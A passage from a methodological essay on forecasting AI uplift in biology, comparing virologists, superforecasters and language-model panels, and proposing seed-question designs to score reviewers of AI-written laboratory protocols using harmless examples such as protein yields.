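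Their significance test may also have missed a real difference. It compares averages, and a few very high forecasts can shift an average a lot, as with the ground beef. The superforecasters' median for the internet group was 8% and the specialists' was 20%, yet the p-value was 0.73. A rank-based test would have suited these data better.

The ranking also depends on the question. The superforecasters were the better group to ask how many beginners would succeed, and the virologists were furthest from the actual success rates. But the ratio between the virologists' two forecasts was 1.3, almost exactly what Hong and colleagues estimated from all five tasks, so the virologists may have been better at predicting how much the models would help. The estimate is too uncertain to settle this, since its range also includes the superforecasters' ratio, and dividing one median by another only approximates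 what a typical forecaster thought.

Virologists may have overestimated beginners because the beginners they know have supervisors, though nobody tested this explanation. The forecasters were predicting how untrained people would cope without help, and a career in virology provides little practice at that. Specialist knowledge should matter more for the more technical question of whether a protocol is sound, so the trial provides little evidence about who should judge protocols.

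Even the trial's designers, who had consulted experts and run pilot tests, badly misjudged how hard the tasks would be. Growing cells was easier than they expected, while assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science studies.

### Twelve questions from one trial

Parry and colleagues also ranked the forecasters on 12 questions that the trial had answered, using s-scores, which reward quantiles for being both accurate and informative. Under a common rule of this kind, a forecaster who gives 20% as her 95% quantile for a success rate loses 0.05 × 13.4, or about 0.7 points, if the true rate is 6.6%. If it is 30%, she loses 0.95 × 10, or 9.5 points. Unlike the classical model's calibration score, this penalty grows with the distance between the quantile and the truth.

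The top fifth of the ranking contained ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If the groups had been equally good, a top 15 without any of the 17 virologists would occur about 1.5% of the time. That is stronger evidence than the comparison of medians. But all 12 answers came from the same laboratory and the same participants. If the beginners had done surprisingly well, many of the answers would have been higher, and the forecasters who expected high success rates might have filled the top places. The ranking is therefore much weaker evidence of who would be right about the next trial.

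These 12 questions could have served as seeds. Most of the panels in Cooke's later database used about that many, and the trial answered them within months. An analyst could have scored each forecaster's calibration and information, then compared an equally weighted pool with a performance-weighted one. Parry and colleagues don't report calibration scores or pools, so their account doesn't show whether performance weighting would have brought the panel closer to the next result.

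One study asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3% for the whole sample and 0.18% for the fifth who did best on the seed questions. Using only the top fifth resembles applying a cut-off in the classical model and weighting everyone above it equally. But the seed questions were about beginners in a laboratory, while the target also depends on what governments, scientists and criminals do, so there is only weak reason to prefer the lower figure.

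After the results came out, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their probability of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also forecast what would happen if researchers repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast of the success rate with language models was 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030.

Those forecasts have the advantage that a new trial could check them, but a trial of the same size would be imprecise. If the true rate were 7%, chance alone would usually put the result among 77 people between 1% and 13%, so forecasts of 4% and 11% could both look right. Success rates on single tasks, such as growing cells, would distinguish the forecasters better because more people succeed at them.

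One trial author described the forecasts collected beforehand as a very useful reference point, in reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Without those forecasts, anyone could have claimed afterwards to have expected the result.

### The opposite mistake on a written test

In an earlier survey, specialists and forecasters made the opposite mistake. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when language models would reach various levels of skill. One of these levels was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virology experiments. The median respondent thought this would not happen until after 2030. The researchers then had virologists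 and models take the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025.

Lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, 78% of the specialists had doctorates and 59% claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. The generalists had done very well in geopolitical tournaments, but they also expected it to take several years.

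People therefore underestimated what models could do on a written test and overestimated how much they would help beginners at the bench. An analyst who used written tests as seed questions would have concluded that people were too pessimistic about AI. If she had then raised the forecasts for the laboratory trial, she would have made them worse. This is one reason seed questions should have the same kind of outcome as the target question.

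The two mistakes may be connected. By the summer of 2025, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's post. Some forecasters in the later survey probably knew about such results and assumed that good written answers would lead to successful experiments. Nobody asked them, so this is a guess, but Hong and colleagues do conclude that scores on written tests may exaggerate how much models help with physical work.

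Specialists and generalists sometimes agree closely. In the survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues, the specialists' median estimate of the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models matched the top virologists, and the generalists gave similar answers. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reports that six specialists and five superforecasters gave similar medians when they reviewed its risk estimates. Such agreement is reassuring only if the groups make different mistakes, but both groups made the same mistake on the virology test.

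### Panels made of language models

Lorenz and Fritz built a Delphi panel entirely from language models. They gave five copies of a model different roles, such as malware analyst or threat intelligence analyst. Each copy read the same evidence and gave an estimate, a range and its reasons. Another copy acted as facilitator between rounds. The program averaged the final estimates or took their median.

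Three cybersecurity benchmarks for AI agents provided known answers for checking such estimates. For example, the panel saw how 19 agents had performed on one benchmark and estimated the success rate of a twentieth. The estimates from panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for always guessing the average of the other agents.

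The task was easier than these correlations suggest. On the benchmark with three types of task, the average for each type had a correlation of 0.79 with the true rates, because some types are much easier than others. Within a single type, the panels' correlation was 0.71. On the other two benchmarks, the correlation disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz withheld the agents' names and the description of the benchmark. The models were largely using what they knew about the named agents to judge how one compared with the others. A reviewer of an untried protocol has no such list of closely related protocols with known results.

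The panels' ranges were much worse than their estimates. Depending on the benchmark, the ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, and Lorenz and Fritz warn readers not to treat them as calibrated. The test used only one round of answers, so it doesn't show whether discussion between copies of a model improves accuracy.

They then compared the models with human panels on questions that have no known answer. Two human panels had estimated the chance that criminals with AI help would succeed in developing malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of them by 5.0 points. Nobody knows which human panel was closer to the truth, so this shows only that the models' answers were within the range of human opinion.

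The models' estimates matched people's less closely on the ice sheets' contribution to sea level. For 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The original study used Cooke's protocol, but Lorenz and Fritz weighted the copies of each model equally instead of scoring them on seed questions. Scoring them would have put models and people on the same scale, though the answers to an older study's seed questions might already have been in a model's training data.

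Giving a model different roles added little variety to its answers. In the first round of another comparison, two roles played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points per question, while the same role played by two models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five copies of one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five. If each copy's errors have a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.9 with every other copy's, averaging five copies only reduces the variance to 92.

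A model panel is easy to rerun, which helps the analyst find badly worded questions. In a ransomware study, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000, then asked for the size of the ransom. Four of the five panelists in each model panel first multiplied the two figures, which gave $165,000. The researchers found the mistake in the panelists' written reasoning and reworded the question. GPT-5.1's estimates then came within 6% of the human median. Human experts can make the same kind of mistake, as the neurologist with the unfamiliar scale may have done, but calling them back takes much longer.

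### Weighting several models by their scores

Using several different models adds variety, but some will be much weaker than others. Zheng and Zhang (2026) adapted Cooke's idea to this problem in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*. They asked each model for a probability for every answer to questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions with up to ten possible answers. They set the weights for each subject using 20% of its questions as seeds, then tested the pool on the remaining 80%.

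Their weights are simpler than the classical model's. Each language model's weight depends on its average logarithmic score on the seeds, with no separate calibration test, information score or cut-off. Under the formula as published, a language model that typically gives the right answer an 80% chance gets twice the weight of one that typically gives it 40%. In the classical model, a good expert's weight is often thousands of times a poor one's.

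The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU-Pro.

| | Three strong models | Seven models of mixed quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Equal weights | 86.0% | 83.8% |
| Seed-based weights, the same for every subject | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| Seed-based weights, separate for each subject | 88.0% | 87.8% |

Adding four weaker models reduced the accuracy of the equally weighted pool by more than two points, while the accuracy of the pool with separate weights for each subject hardly changed. This fits the earlier result that equal weights are hard to improve on when the experts are similar but do badly when some are much worse. The best single model did about as well as the weighted pool, but an analyst would still need seed questions to identify that model. The weighted pool's main advantage was that it was less often confidently wrong. It gave a wrong answer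 with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of the questions, compared with 3.3% for the best of the seven models.

With subject-specific weights, the seven-model panel's accuracy rose from 85.85% with five seed questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty. With the same weights for every subject, it rose from 86.52% to 86.78%. Using the same weights for every subject was more accurate with five seeds because five questions per subject were too few to measure the differences between subjects.

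These conditions were very favourable to weighting, because the seed questions were a random sample from the same subjects as the test questions and so resembled them about as closely as possible. Few laboratory subjects have fifty experiments with known results that could not have been in any model's training data.

### Widening a model's ranges

Seed questions can also be used to correct a model instead of setting its weight. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 language models for 400 population statistics, such as the share of people in a country with high blood pressure. Each model gave an estimate and a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, but giving a model more time to reason did not consistently help. In a smaller test, letting models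 search the web made their estimates worse overall.

The researchers then applied conformal prediction, which widens ranges according to how far off the model was on questions with known answers. For each of these calibration questions, the analyst divides the model's error by the width of its range:

score = |true value − estimate| / width of the range

With 19 calibration questions, the analyst takes the largest score, q, and replaces the range for each new question with the estimate plus or minus q times the stated width. If the new question resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. It will exceed the other 19 only one time in 20, so the new range will contain the truth at least 95% of the time. With more calibration questions, the analyst can use a score slightly below the largest.

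Suppose a model estimates that 20% of cells will survive freezing, with a range from 17% to 23%, and q is 2. The range is 6 points wide, so the new range extends 12 points on each side of the estimate, from 8% to 32%. Hobor and colleagues report that q was usually between 2 and 5, and describe this as widening the ranges two to five times. Their formula makes the ranges four to ten times as wide, because the new range extends q widths on each side of the estimate.

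The correction brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model and subject. The recommended minimum is 15 calibration questions for each model and subject, although at least 19 are needed for the argument above to reach 95%.

Wider ranges are more likely to include the true value, but they add no information about what it is. The correction uses the same q for every question on a subject, so the analyst can't use it to identify which answers are badly wrong. It also depends on the calibration questions resembling the new ones, just as the classical model depends on its seed questions. A correction based on questions about population statistics would guarantee nothing about the model's ranges for protein yields.

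### Scoring every source on the same seeds

Only one of these studies checked anyone's probabilities against physical laboratory results.

| Study | What the researchers checked the answers against |
|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues | Success rates in the wet-lab trial |
| Williams, Righetti and colleagues | Models' scores on a written virology test |
| Lorenz and Fritz | AI agents' scores on computer security tasks, and human panels' opinions |
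| Zheng and Zhang | Correct answers to exam questions |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics |

None of these studies shows how well a language model predicts whether an experiment will work. The models were tested on computer tasks, exams and statistics, whereas the people forecast a laboratory trial whose outcome depended on real cells and contamination.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) comes closer, although it doesn't elicit probabilities. It gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next, and had the agents choose the next step. The researchers graded each choice on 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.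 An agent loses marks for disagreeing with the laboratory, even if its own choice would have worked, so these scores don't measure how well it predicts success. But the models are newer than those in the panel studies, so the poor ranges found by Lorenz and Fritz, and by Hobor and colleagues, may not describe the best current models.

Cooke's calibration and information scores use only the stated quantiles and the true values, so an analyst can calculate them for a virologist, a superforecaster or a language model without deciding in advance which kind of adviser is best. A language model as overconfident as expert B in the earlier example would get the same tiny weight when combined with a well-calibrated person.

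A comparison of specialists, forecasters and language models is fair only if they all answer the same questions from the same briefing, before they could know the results. For language models, the questions must therefore concern experiments that are unpublished or were completed after the model's training data ends. If a model answers 100 seed questions and the people answer 15, the analyst should compare them on the 15 they share, because the calibration score gets stricter as the number of seed questions grows. Several copies of one model should share one expert's weight, however many roles they play.

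The analyst could still use the remaining 85 seeds to widen the model's ranges, and then score the corrected ranges on the 15 that everyone answered.

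## Estimating whether an untried AI-designed protocol would work at the bench

Evaluators who want to know whether an AI-written protocol would work usually grade its text against a rubric, a list of what a good protocol for the task must contain. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes the version published by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. A model writes instructions for reaching a laboratory goal, and a language model grades them from 0 to 10. A protocol earns a score only if it meets every requirement for that score and all lower ones. The grader marks each protocol ten times, and the Institute reports the median.

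The score is meant to reflect the chance that the protocol would succeed if someone followed it as written. A 10 means a chance of about 100%, and any protocol below 5 lacks something essential. The score therefore depends on the judgment of the specialists who wrote the rubric, which the grader applies to every protocol. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that only a few specialists decided how the requirements translate into chances of success. Checking those estimates would require running protocols with various scores and counting how many worked.

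### What a rubric score can show

In one of the Institute's tasks, a model must write instructions for making petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants. The grader gave 86% of the protocols from OpenAI's o1-preview a score of at least 5, which counts as feasible. Human specialists then graded a small sample of these feasible protocols and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the protocol used a generic vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene, although the rubric requires a named one.

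These lower scores don't show that the protocols would fail, because the specialists followed the rubric closely instead of using their own judgment. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the vector matters much to success. They also warn that the grader gives low scores to valid methods the rubric's writers didn't think of, and sometimes gives credit for details the protocol doesn't contain.

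The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models first produced protocols that passed this grading in late 2024. A wet lab then tested selected protocols for the Institute and confirmed that they were feasible. This is better evidence than paper grading alone, but how much better depends on how many protocols the lab ran and how it chose them. If it ran ten high-scoring protocols and eight worked, the rubric might be very good at predicting success, or 80% of protocols might work whatever their score. Also running some low-scoring protocols would distinguish these explanations.

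Success in writing protocols may also not carry over to laboratory work. The Institute found that non-experts using AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task as non-experts with only the internet. The 2025 trial found no clear difference when beginners did the laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing such results directly, and these two studies differed in their tasks and participants. But an evaluator who had only the first result could easily have overestimated how much AI would help in the second study.

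Researchers often check a grading model by comparing its scores with human graders' scores. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* reports that an automatic grader matched human experts in early tests, though it calls for a more rigorous study. If the rubric leaves out something that matters at the bench, the automatic grader and the human graders will both miss it.

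Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built ProtoPilot, a system that writes protocols and turns them into code for laboratory robots. In *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, they compared rubric scores with the opinions of three laboratory scientists, who ranked the protocols of seven AI systems on 34 tasks without knowing which system had written which. Across the seven systems, the rubric scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the scientists' preferences.

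However, the scientists often disagreed. Their agreement (Kendall's W) was 0.495 on a scale from 0 to 1, which for three raters implies an average correlation of only about 0.24 between two people's rankings. Averaging over many tasks removes much of this disagreement, so reviewing protocols on paper can show which system writes better ones even if one reviewer's opinion of one protocol is unreliable.

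### Nobody seems to have scored the reviewers

A limited literature search found no published study that tested reviewers of AI-written protocols on seed questions with known bench results, though evaluators may have done this privately. The closest published practice is to train the experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA protocol to estimate how much language models would help people carry out harmful plans. The organizers give experts "simple calibration exercises" and forecasting advice, and superforecasters question their reasoning during the discussion. Such exercises may improve an expert's ranges, but the analyst also has to keep the scores to learn whose ranges to trust.

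*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains why seed questions are hard to find for biological risks. Experts on cyberattacks can use decades of incident records, while experts on biological attacks have to reason about events that have not happened. This justifies having no seed questions about attacks, but a laboratory can still create them for harmless protocols by running the protocols and recording what happens.

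### Writing the question

Making a harmless protein in bacteria is a routine example. A technician puts the protein's gene into the bacteria, grows them, switches the gene on and measures how much protein they make. An AI model might write a protocol for a protein that the laboratory has never made. The analyst has to settle the details in the table before asking reviewers whether that protocol will work, because they could interpret the question in several ways.

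| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Who does the work | A technician with two years' experience of growing bacteria |
| Equipment and materials | The laboratory's own equipment, and reagents from an attached list |
| Permitted changes | Correcting obvious typing errors, but nothing else |
| Attempts | Up to three in four weeks, each with fresh cells |
| Success | At least 10 milligrams of the protein per litre, measured by someone who doesn't know which protocol was used |

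OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) shows how much the operator can matter. GPT-5 suggested changes to a standard method for joining pieces of DNA and putting them into bacteria, and the start-up Red Queen Bio tested them. People and a robot each ran the standard method and one modified version. The robot got about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the people did, but the modified version beat the standard one by a factor of 2.1 when the robot did the work and 2.4 when people did. The operator would therefore have greatly changed the answer to a question about the number of colonies, but not to one about the improvement over the standard method. Where a standard method exists, the analyst should usually have the laboratory run it alongside the new protocol and ask experts to predict the ratio of the two results.

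Whether a protocol works can also depend on the equipment. Jiang and colleagues had a rival system, LabScript-AI, write code for four kinds of laboratory robot. Its code passed the checks for 9% of tasks on one robot and 56% on another. In a pilot for *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), an AI model repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no such button. The paper therefore recommends choosing equipment that matches the situation of interest.

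The rule on permitted changes determines whether the reviewer is judging a first draft or a corrected protocol. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, a model wrote scripts for a robot to join pieces of DNA. Many drafts contained programming errors, but the model fixed them once it saw the error messages, and all three experiments then worked. It had done worse in simulation, perhaps because it didn't always check its scripts there. A reviewer could reasonably have given the corrected script a much higher chance of working than the first draft.

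The threshold for success can change the estimate just as much. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked beginners to make proinsulin, a harmless protein, in bacteria, and counted any detectable trace as a success. A protocol could pass that test while producing far less than 10 milligrams per litre. In the 2025 trial, Hong and colleagues set two standards for growing human cells. Full success required participants to regrow the cells three times in a row with more than 85% alive, while a partial milestone required them to do it only once with more than 70% alive. A reviewer who understands the biology can still badly misjudge the probability by assuming the wrong standard.

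### A flawed design or a slip in the work

A protocol can fail because its instructions are wrong or because someone made a mistake while following them. Repeating the protocol can overcome a mistake but not a wrong instruction. As in the earlier example, a 30% chance on each of three independent attempts gives a 66% chance of at least one success. If instead half of such protocols never work and the rest work 60% of the time, the chance on the first attempt is still 30%, but the chance of at least one success in three is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or 47%.

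The two cases also differ in what the laboratory should do after a failure.

| | Every protocol works 30% of the time | Half never work, half work 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance on the first attempt | 30% | 30% |
| Chance on the second, after one failure | 30% | 17% |
| Chance on the third, after two failures | 30% | 8% |
| Chance of at least one success in three | 66% | 47% |

In the first case, each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In the second, a laboratory that has failed twice should probably change the protocol. The analyst should therefore ask reviewers separately how likely the design is to be sound, meaning that a skilled technician could get it to work, and how often this technician would succeed if it is sound.

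An earlier attempt can also make a later one more likely to succeed. Romero-Severson and colleagues allowed each of their ten participants two attempts and had a specialist advise those who got stuck. Three of the five participants who used OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, and one more did on the second. In the internet-only group, one of five succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second. (The paper gives this group's total as three of five, but these counts add up to two.) Advice after a failure changes the conditions of the next attempt, so the question has to state whether help is allowed.

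Experts may find it easier to judge one stage at a time. Pencharz and colleagues suggest grading each step separately and multiplying the probabilities, assuming that the steps are independent. In the 2025 trial, multiplying the separate success rates gave a figure that was far too low. The analyst can avoid assuming independence by asking experts for the chance that each stage works given that all the earlier ones did. In the internet-only group of the proinsulin study, four of five participants completed the first day's work, one of those four completed the second day's, and that person completed the third's. Multiplying these rates (4/5 × 1/4 × 1) gives 1/5, the share of participants who finished.

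It can be hard to tell why a protocol failed. ProtoPilot wrote instructions for making 16 altered versions of two genes, and the laboratory confirmed 15 of them. The other failed at the DNA-copying step, which suggests a problem with the design of that version, although a mistake with that one sample could have the same effect. In a later experiment, bacteria grew on a plate that should have stayed empty. ProtoPilot attributed this to an antibiotic that had stopped working and instructions to spread too much liquid on the plates. The next run used fresh antibiotic and less liquid, and the problem disappeared. Because both changed at once, it is unclear whether the cause was the old antibiotic or a bad instruction. A laboratory that wants to use failures as evidence should change one thing at a time and run a method known to work beside each new protocol. If both fail, the materials or the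 technician are the more likely cause.

### One reviewer's answer, step by step

Outside specialists first check the wording, and the reviewers answer the seed questions alone. The panel can then judge the new protocol by following the IDEA steps, in which reviewers make private estimates before and after a discussion.

One reviewer might think that the protein protocol has a 70% chance of being sound. Assuming it is sound, she gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of 1, 6 and 30 milligrams per litre for the yield of a single attempt. The classical model spreads the probability evenly between her quantiles, which gives a 42.5% chance of reaching 10 milligrams per litre. Her overall chance of reaching that yield in one attempt is 0.7 × 0.425, or about 30%.

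Her chance of success within three attempts depends on why her range is so wide. If the yield varies independently from one attempt to the next, her chance is 0.7 × (1 − 0.575³), or 57%. If every attempt would give about the same yield and she doesn't know what it is, her chance stays at 30%. To find out which applies, the analyst can ask what she would expect from a second attempt if the first gave 4 milligrams. Most of her uncertainty is about the protein if her new range is narrow and centred on 4, and about variation between attempts if her range hardly changes.

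The analyst then averages the reviewers' probabilities, unless the seed questions give a strong reason to weight some reviewers more than others. The decision-maker should receive the final figure with the panel's record on the seed questions and the exact question the panel answered, because a figure of 45% is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts it covers.

### Choosing the seed protocols

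The best seeds would be AI-written protocols that a laboratory has run but not published, so that neither people nor language models could know the results. Reviewers should see each protocol as it was before the laboratory ran it, without corrections made after a failure.

The seed set has to include failures. If 30% of AI-written protocols work, but 90% of those in the seed set did because laboratories kept mostly their successes, a reviewer who gives every protocol a 90% chance would look perfectly calibrated but be far too optimistic about new ones. The analyst should therefore use every protocol the laboratory ran, or a random sample of them.

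Seeds should also come from several laboratories, techniques and AI models, because results that share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent results. In the design below, four laboratories each run four protocols, and each technique and model also appears in four of the 16 seeds. One faulty incubator or error-prone model can therefore spoil at most a quarter of them.

| | Making a protein | Copying DNA | Freezing cells | Measuring an enzyme |
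|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | Model W | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
| Laboratory 2 | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Model W |
| Laboratory 3 | Model Y | Model Z | Model W | Model X |
| Laboratory 4 | Model Z | Model W | Model X | Model Y |

If half of the 16 protocols produced nothing measurable, the analyst would have only eight results for scoring quantiles. It would be better to fill the table twice with different protocols, which would give 32 yes/no results and about 16 measured ones. The measured results would be enough for a classical-model score, but the yes/no results would reveal only gross errors by a reviewer, such as expecting nearly every protocol to work.

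The analyst also has to decide how many times the laboratory should run each seed. Red Queen Bio first ran each of GPT-5's versions once, then retested the eight best with a wider range of DNA concentrations. Many did worse the second time. This usually happens when someone picks the highest of many single measurements, because some of them were high by luck. A reviewer who correctly predicted a protocol's typical result could look wrong against one lucky reading. The analyst should either have the laboratory run each seed several times and ask reviewers to predict the average, or ask them to predict a single run and say so.

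### Where seeds could come from now

The OpenAI project is the most promising existing source of seeds. Red Queen Bio tested 44 AI-proposed versions of the DNA-joining step and 13 of the step that puts the DNA into bacteria, and compared each with the standard method. Each round of experiments took only one or two days. For the 44 versions, OpenAI charted only the best result so far after each round, so most of the individual results may still be unfamiliar to reviewers. But all 57 came from one model and one laboratory, and they were variations on one procedure. After the first round, the 44 were also partly copies of earlier winners, because the best results went into the next prompt. The 57 results would therefore provide much less information than 57 independent seeds.

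Automated laboratories could supply many more calibration questions. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 worked with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company whose robots ran the experiments, to make protein more cheaply without living cells. The cost fell by 40%. *Using a GPT-5 driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the paper on the same work, reports that the amount of protein per litre rose by 27%. Every experiment of this kind gives a measured yield, which suits quantile questions well. But most of the proposals were new mixtures for the same automated process, so they provide little evidence about whether a person could follow a long set of written instructions.

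Other studies have too few bench results, or too few failures, to test a reviewer's predictions well. The ProtoPilot study reports two failures that were later corrected and one altered gene that was never confirmed, but nearly everything else worked, so a reviewer could score well there by always predicting success. All three DNA assemblies in *ABC-Bench* worked, but a method that works only 40% of the time would still succeed in all three 6% of the time.

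Benchmarks about protocols have the opposite problem, with plenty of questions but no bench results. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 2,000 test cases made by planting one error, such as a wrong temperature or a missing step, in each of a set of sound protocols. It also includes protocols with real mistakes by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, which experts had corrected. These could test whether a reviewer notices flaws, but a flaw doesn't always make an experiment fail. For example, one kind of planted error replaces an exact volume with "an appropriate amount", and an experienced technician would often choose a volume that works.

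In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built 149 tasks from changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real experiments. They state that the benchmark doesn't measure whether models improve results at the bench. The scientists' records might help measure this if they include whether the changed protocol worked.

| Source | Useful for seeds | Main gap |
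|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, joining DNA | 57 AI proposals with measured results | One model, one laboratory and one procedure |
| OpenAI, making protein | Automated experiments with measured yields | New mixtures rather than new procedures |
| Jiang and colleagues | Several techniques, with some failures explained | One system, tested by its builders, with few failures |
| *ABC-Bench* | AI-written scripts run on a real robot | Three runs, all successful |
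| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Pass or fail at each stage | Ten beginners, some of whom had expert help |
| Li and colleagues | Thousands of known errors | Errors checked against corrections, not experiments |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Changes that working scientists made | No bench results |

The UK AI Security Institute may have better material than any of these, because it has rubric scores for its protocols and has had some of them tested. It also plans to measure how well AI systems predict the results of experiments. If the Institute kept the results private and included protocols with low scores, one set of seeds could test human reviewers, AI models and the rubric.

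### Unfamiliar ideas and newer models

Reviewers may be worst at judging the most original protocols. GPT-5's most successful change to the step that puts DNA into bacteria was to spin the cells down, remove half the liquid and mix them again. Scientists usually avoid handling these cells this way because they consider them fragile, but it raised the number of cells that took up the DNA more than thirtyfold. GPT-5 also added two proteins to the joining step. Either protein alone made the reaction less efficient than the standard method, but together they made it 2.6 times as efficient. A careful reviewer who considered each protein separately could easily have rejected the idea.

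Nobody asked reviewers to predict these results, so it isn't known how many would have been wrong. The results also don't show that reviewers should trust unusual ideas, because these are the winners out of 57 proposals, and scepticism about each proposal might have been right most of the time. Seeds could help if the analyst marked the unusual protocols in advance and compared how often they worked with the chances reviewers gave them. A handful of such seeds would show little more than whether reviewers had badly underrated unusual ideas.

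Developers released four new frontier models while the 2025 trial was running, according to METR, so seeds can come from models that nobody uses any more. This matters less for judging a single protocol than for judging a model, because a given set of instructions works equally well whoever wrote it. But the share of protocols that work differs between models, and reviewers need to account for that. If reading a protocol leads a reviewer to double its odds of success, its chance of working is 33% if it came from an older model whose protocols worked 20% of the time, and 75% if it came from a newer model whose protocols work 60% of the time.

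A laboratory can measure that share much faster than it can retest a panel. Running 20 randomly chosen protocols from the new model would give a rough estimate of its success rate, which the analyst could give to the reviewers before they started. The older seeds would still help show who reads protocols well, unless newer models make different kinds of mistakes. Adding a few seeds from each new model and dropping the oldest would show whether they do.

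### Reviewers who ask the same model, and too few of them

Five reviewers who each have a 60% chance of spotting a fatal flaw will all miss it only 1% of the time if they work independently. If all five ask the same AI model to check the protocol and accept its answer, they will miss the flaw whenever the model does, which might be 40% of the time. The risk is greatest if that model also wrote the protocol. Some evaluations already have this weakness. In one version of the Institute's test, the model that wrote the first draft also critiques it. Sivakumar and colleagues had one of the nine models they tested grade all the answers.

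Banning AI models may not solve this. In the 2025 trial, the researchers blocked them on participants' devices and on the network, yet four of the 76 people in the internet-only group later reported using AI tools occasionally. Experts who work at home would be much harder to supervise. It is more practical to ask reviewers for one estimate before they consult a model and another afterwards. The analyst can then see whether the model improves their answers to the seeds and whether it shifts all their estimates in the same direction. Reviewers should have the same help with the seeds as with the target question, or their performance on the seeds will not reflect how they answered the target question.

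Few people are qualified to judge some protocols. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a study of malware, relied on seven experts. ProtoPilot had three raters, and the Institute planned to have two specialists grade each protocol in its samples. A panel this small should normally use equal weights, since one lucky answer could otherwise decide the result. The seeds can then be used to check the pooled forecast. Evaluators could share a set of seeds so that each reviewer builds a record over several panels. In a small field, a reviewer may already have heard how a seed experiment turned out, so the analyst should ask and, if so, leave that seed out for everyone.

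### Running a harmless stand-in

If a laboratory can't run a protocol, perhaps because a key material is scarce, it may be able to run a similar one, such as using the same instructions to make a cheaper protein. The result replaces some opinion, but someone still has to judge how much it indicates about the original protocol.

An analyst can ask experts for that judgment directly. Suppose they give the target a 30% chance of working, and think the stand-in would work 90% of the time if the target would and 40% of the time if it would not. If the stand-in works, the target's chance rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.28), or 49%. If it fails, the chance falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.42), or 7%. A failure is more informative here because the stand-in is easier than the target. A stand-in that nearly everyone can complete would therefore be a poor test of a difficult protocol.

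Romero-Severson and colleagues list safety first among their criteria for a good test protocol. Two others matter especially here: the test should resemble the situation of interest, and it should be hard enough that few people without AI help can complete it. The protocol they chose was too easy, because people without AI mostly managed it, though with some help. They also recommend splitting the test into parts that a participant can do even after failing an earlier part. This would show which stage caused the trouble, and so how likely the same trouble is in the situation of interest.

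### The case for running the experiment

The best argument for physical trials is that experts have mispredicted their results. The 2025 trial showed that virologists, superforecasters and its own designers had all overestimated how much language models would help beginners. Elicitation can't replace trials, because the answers to the seed questions used to test experts' reliability also have to come from experiments. A trial can also reveal problems that no reviewer thought to ask about.

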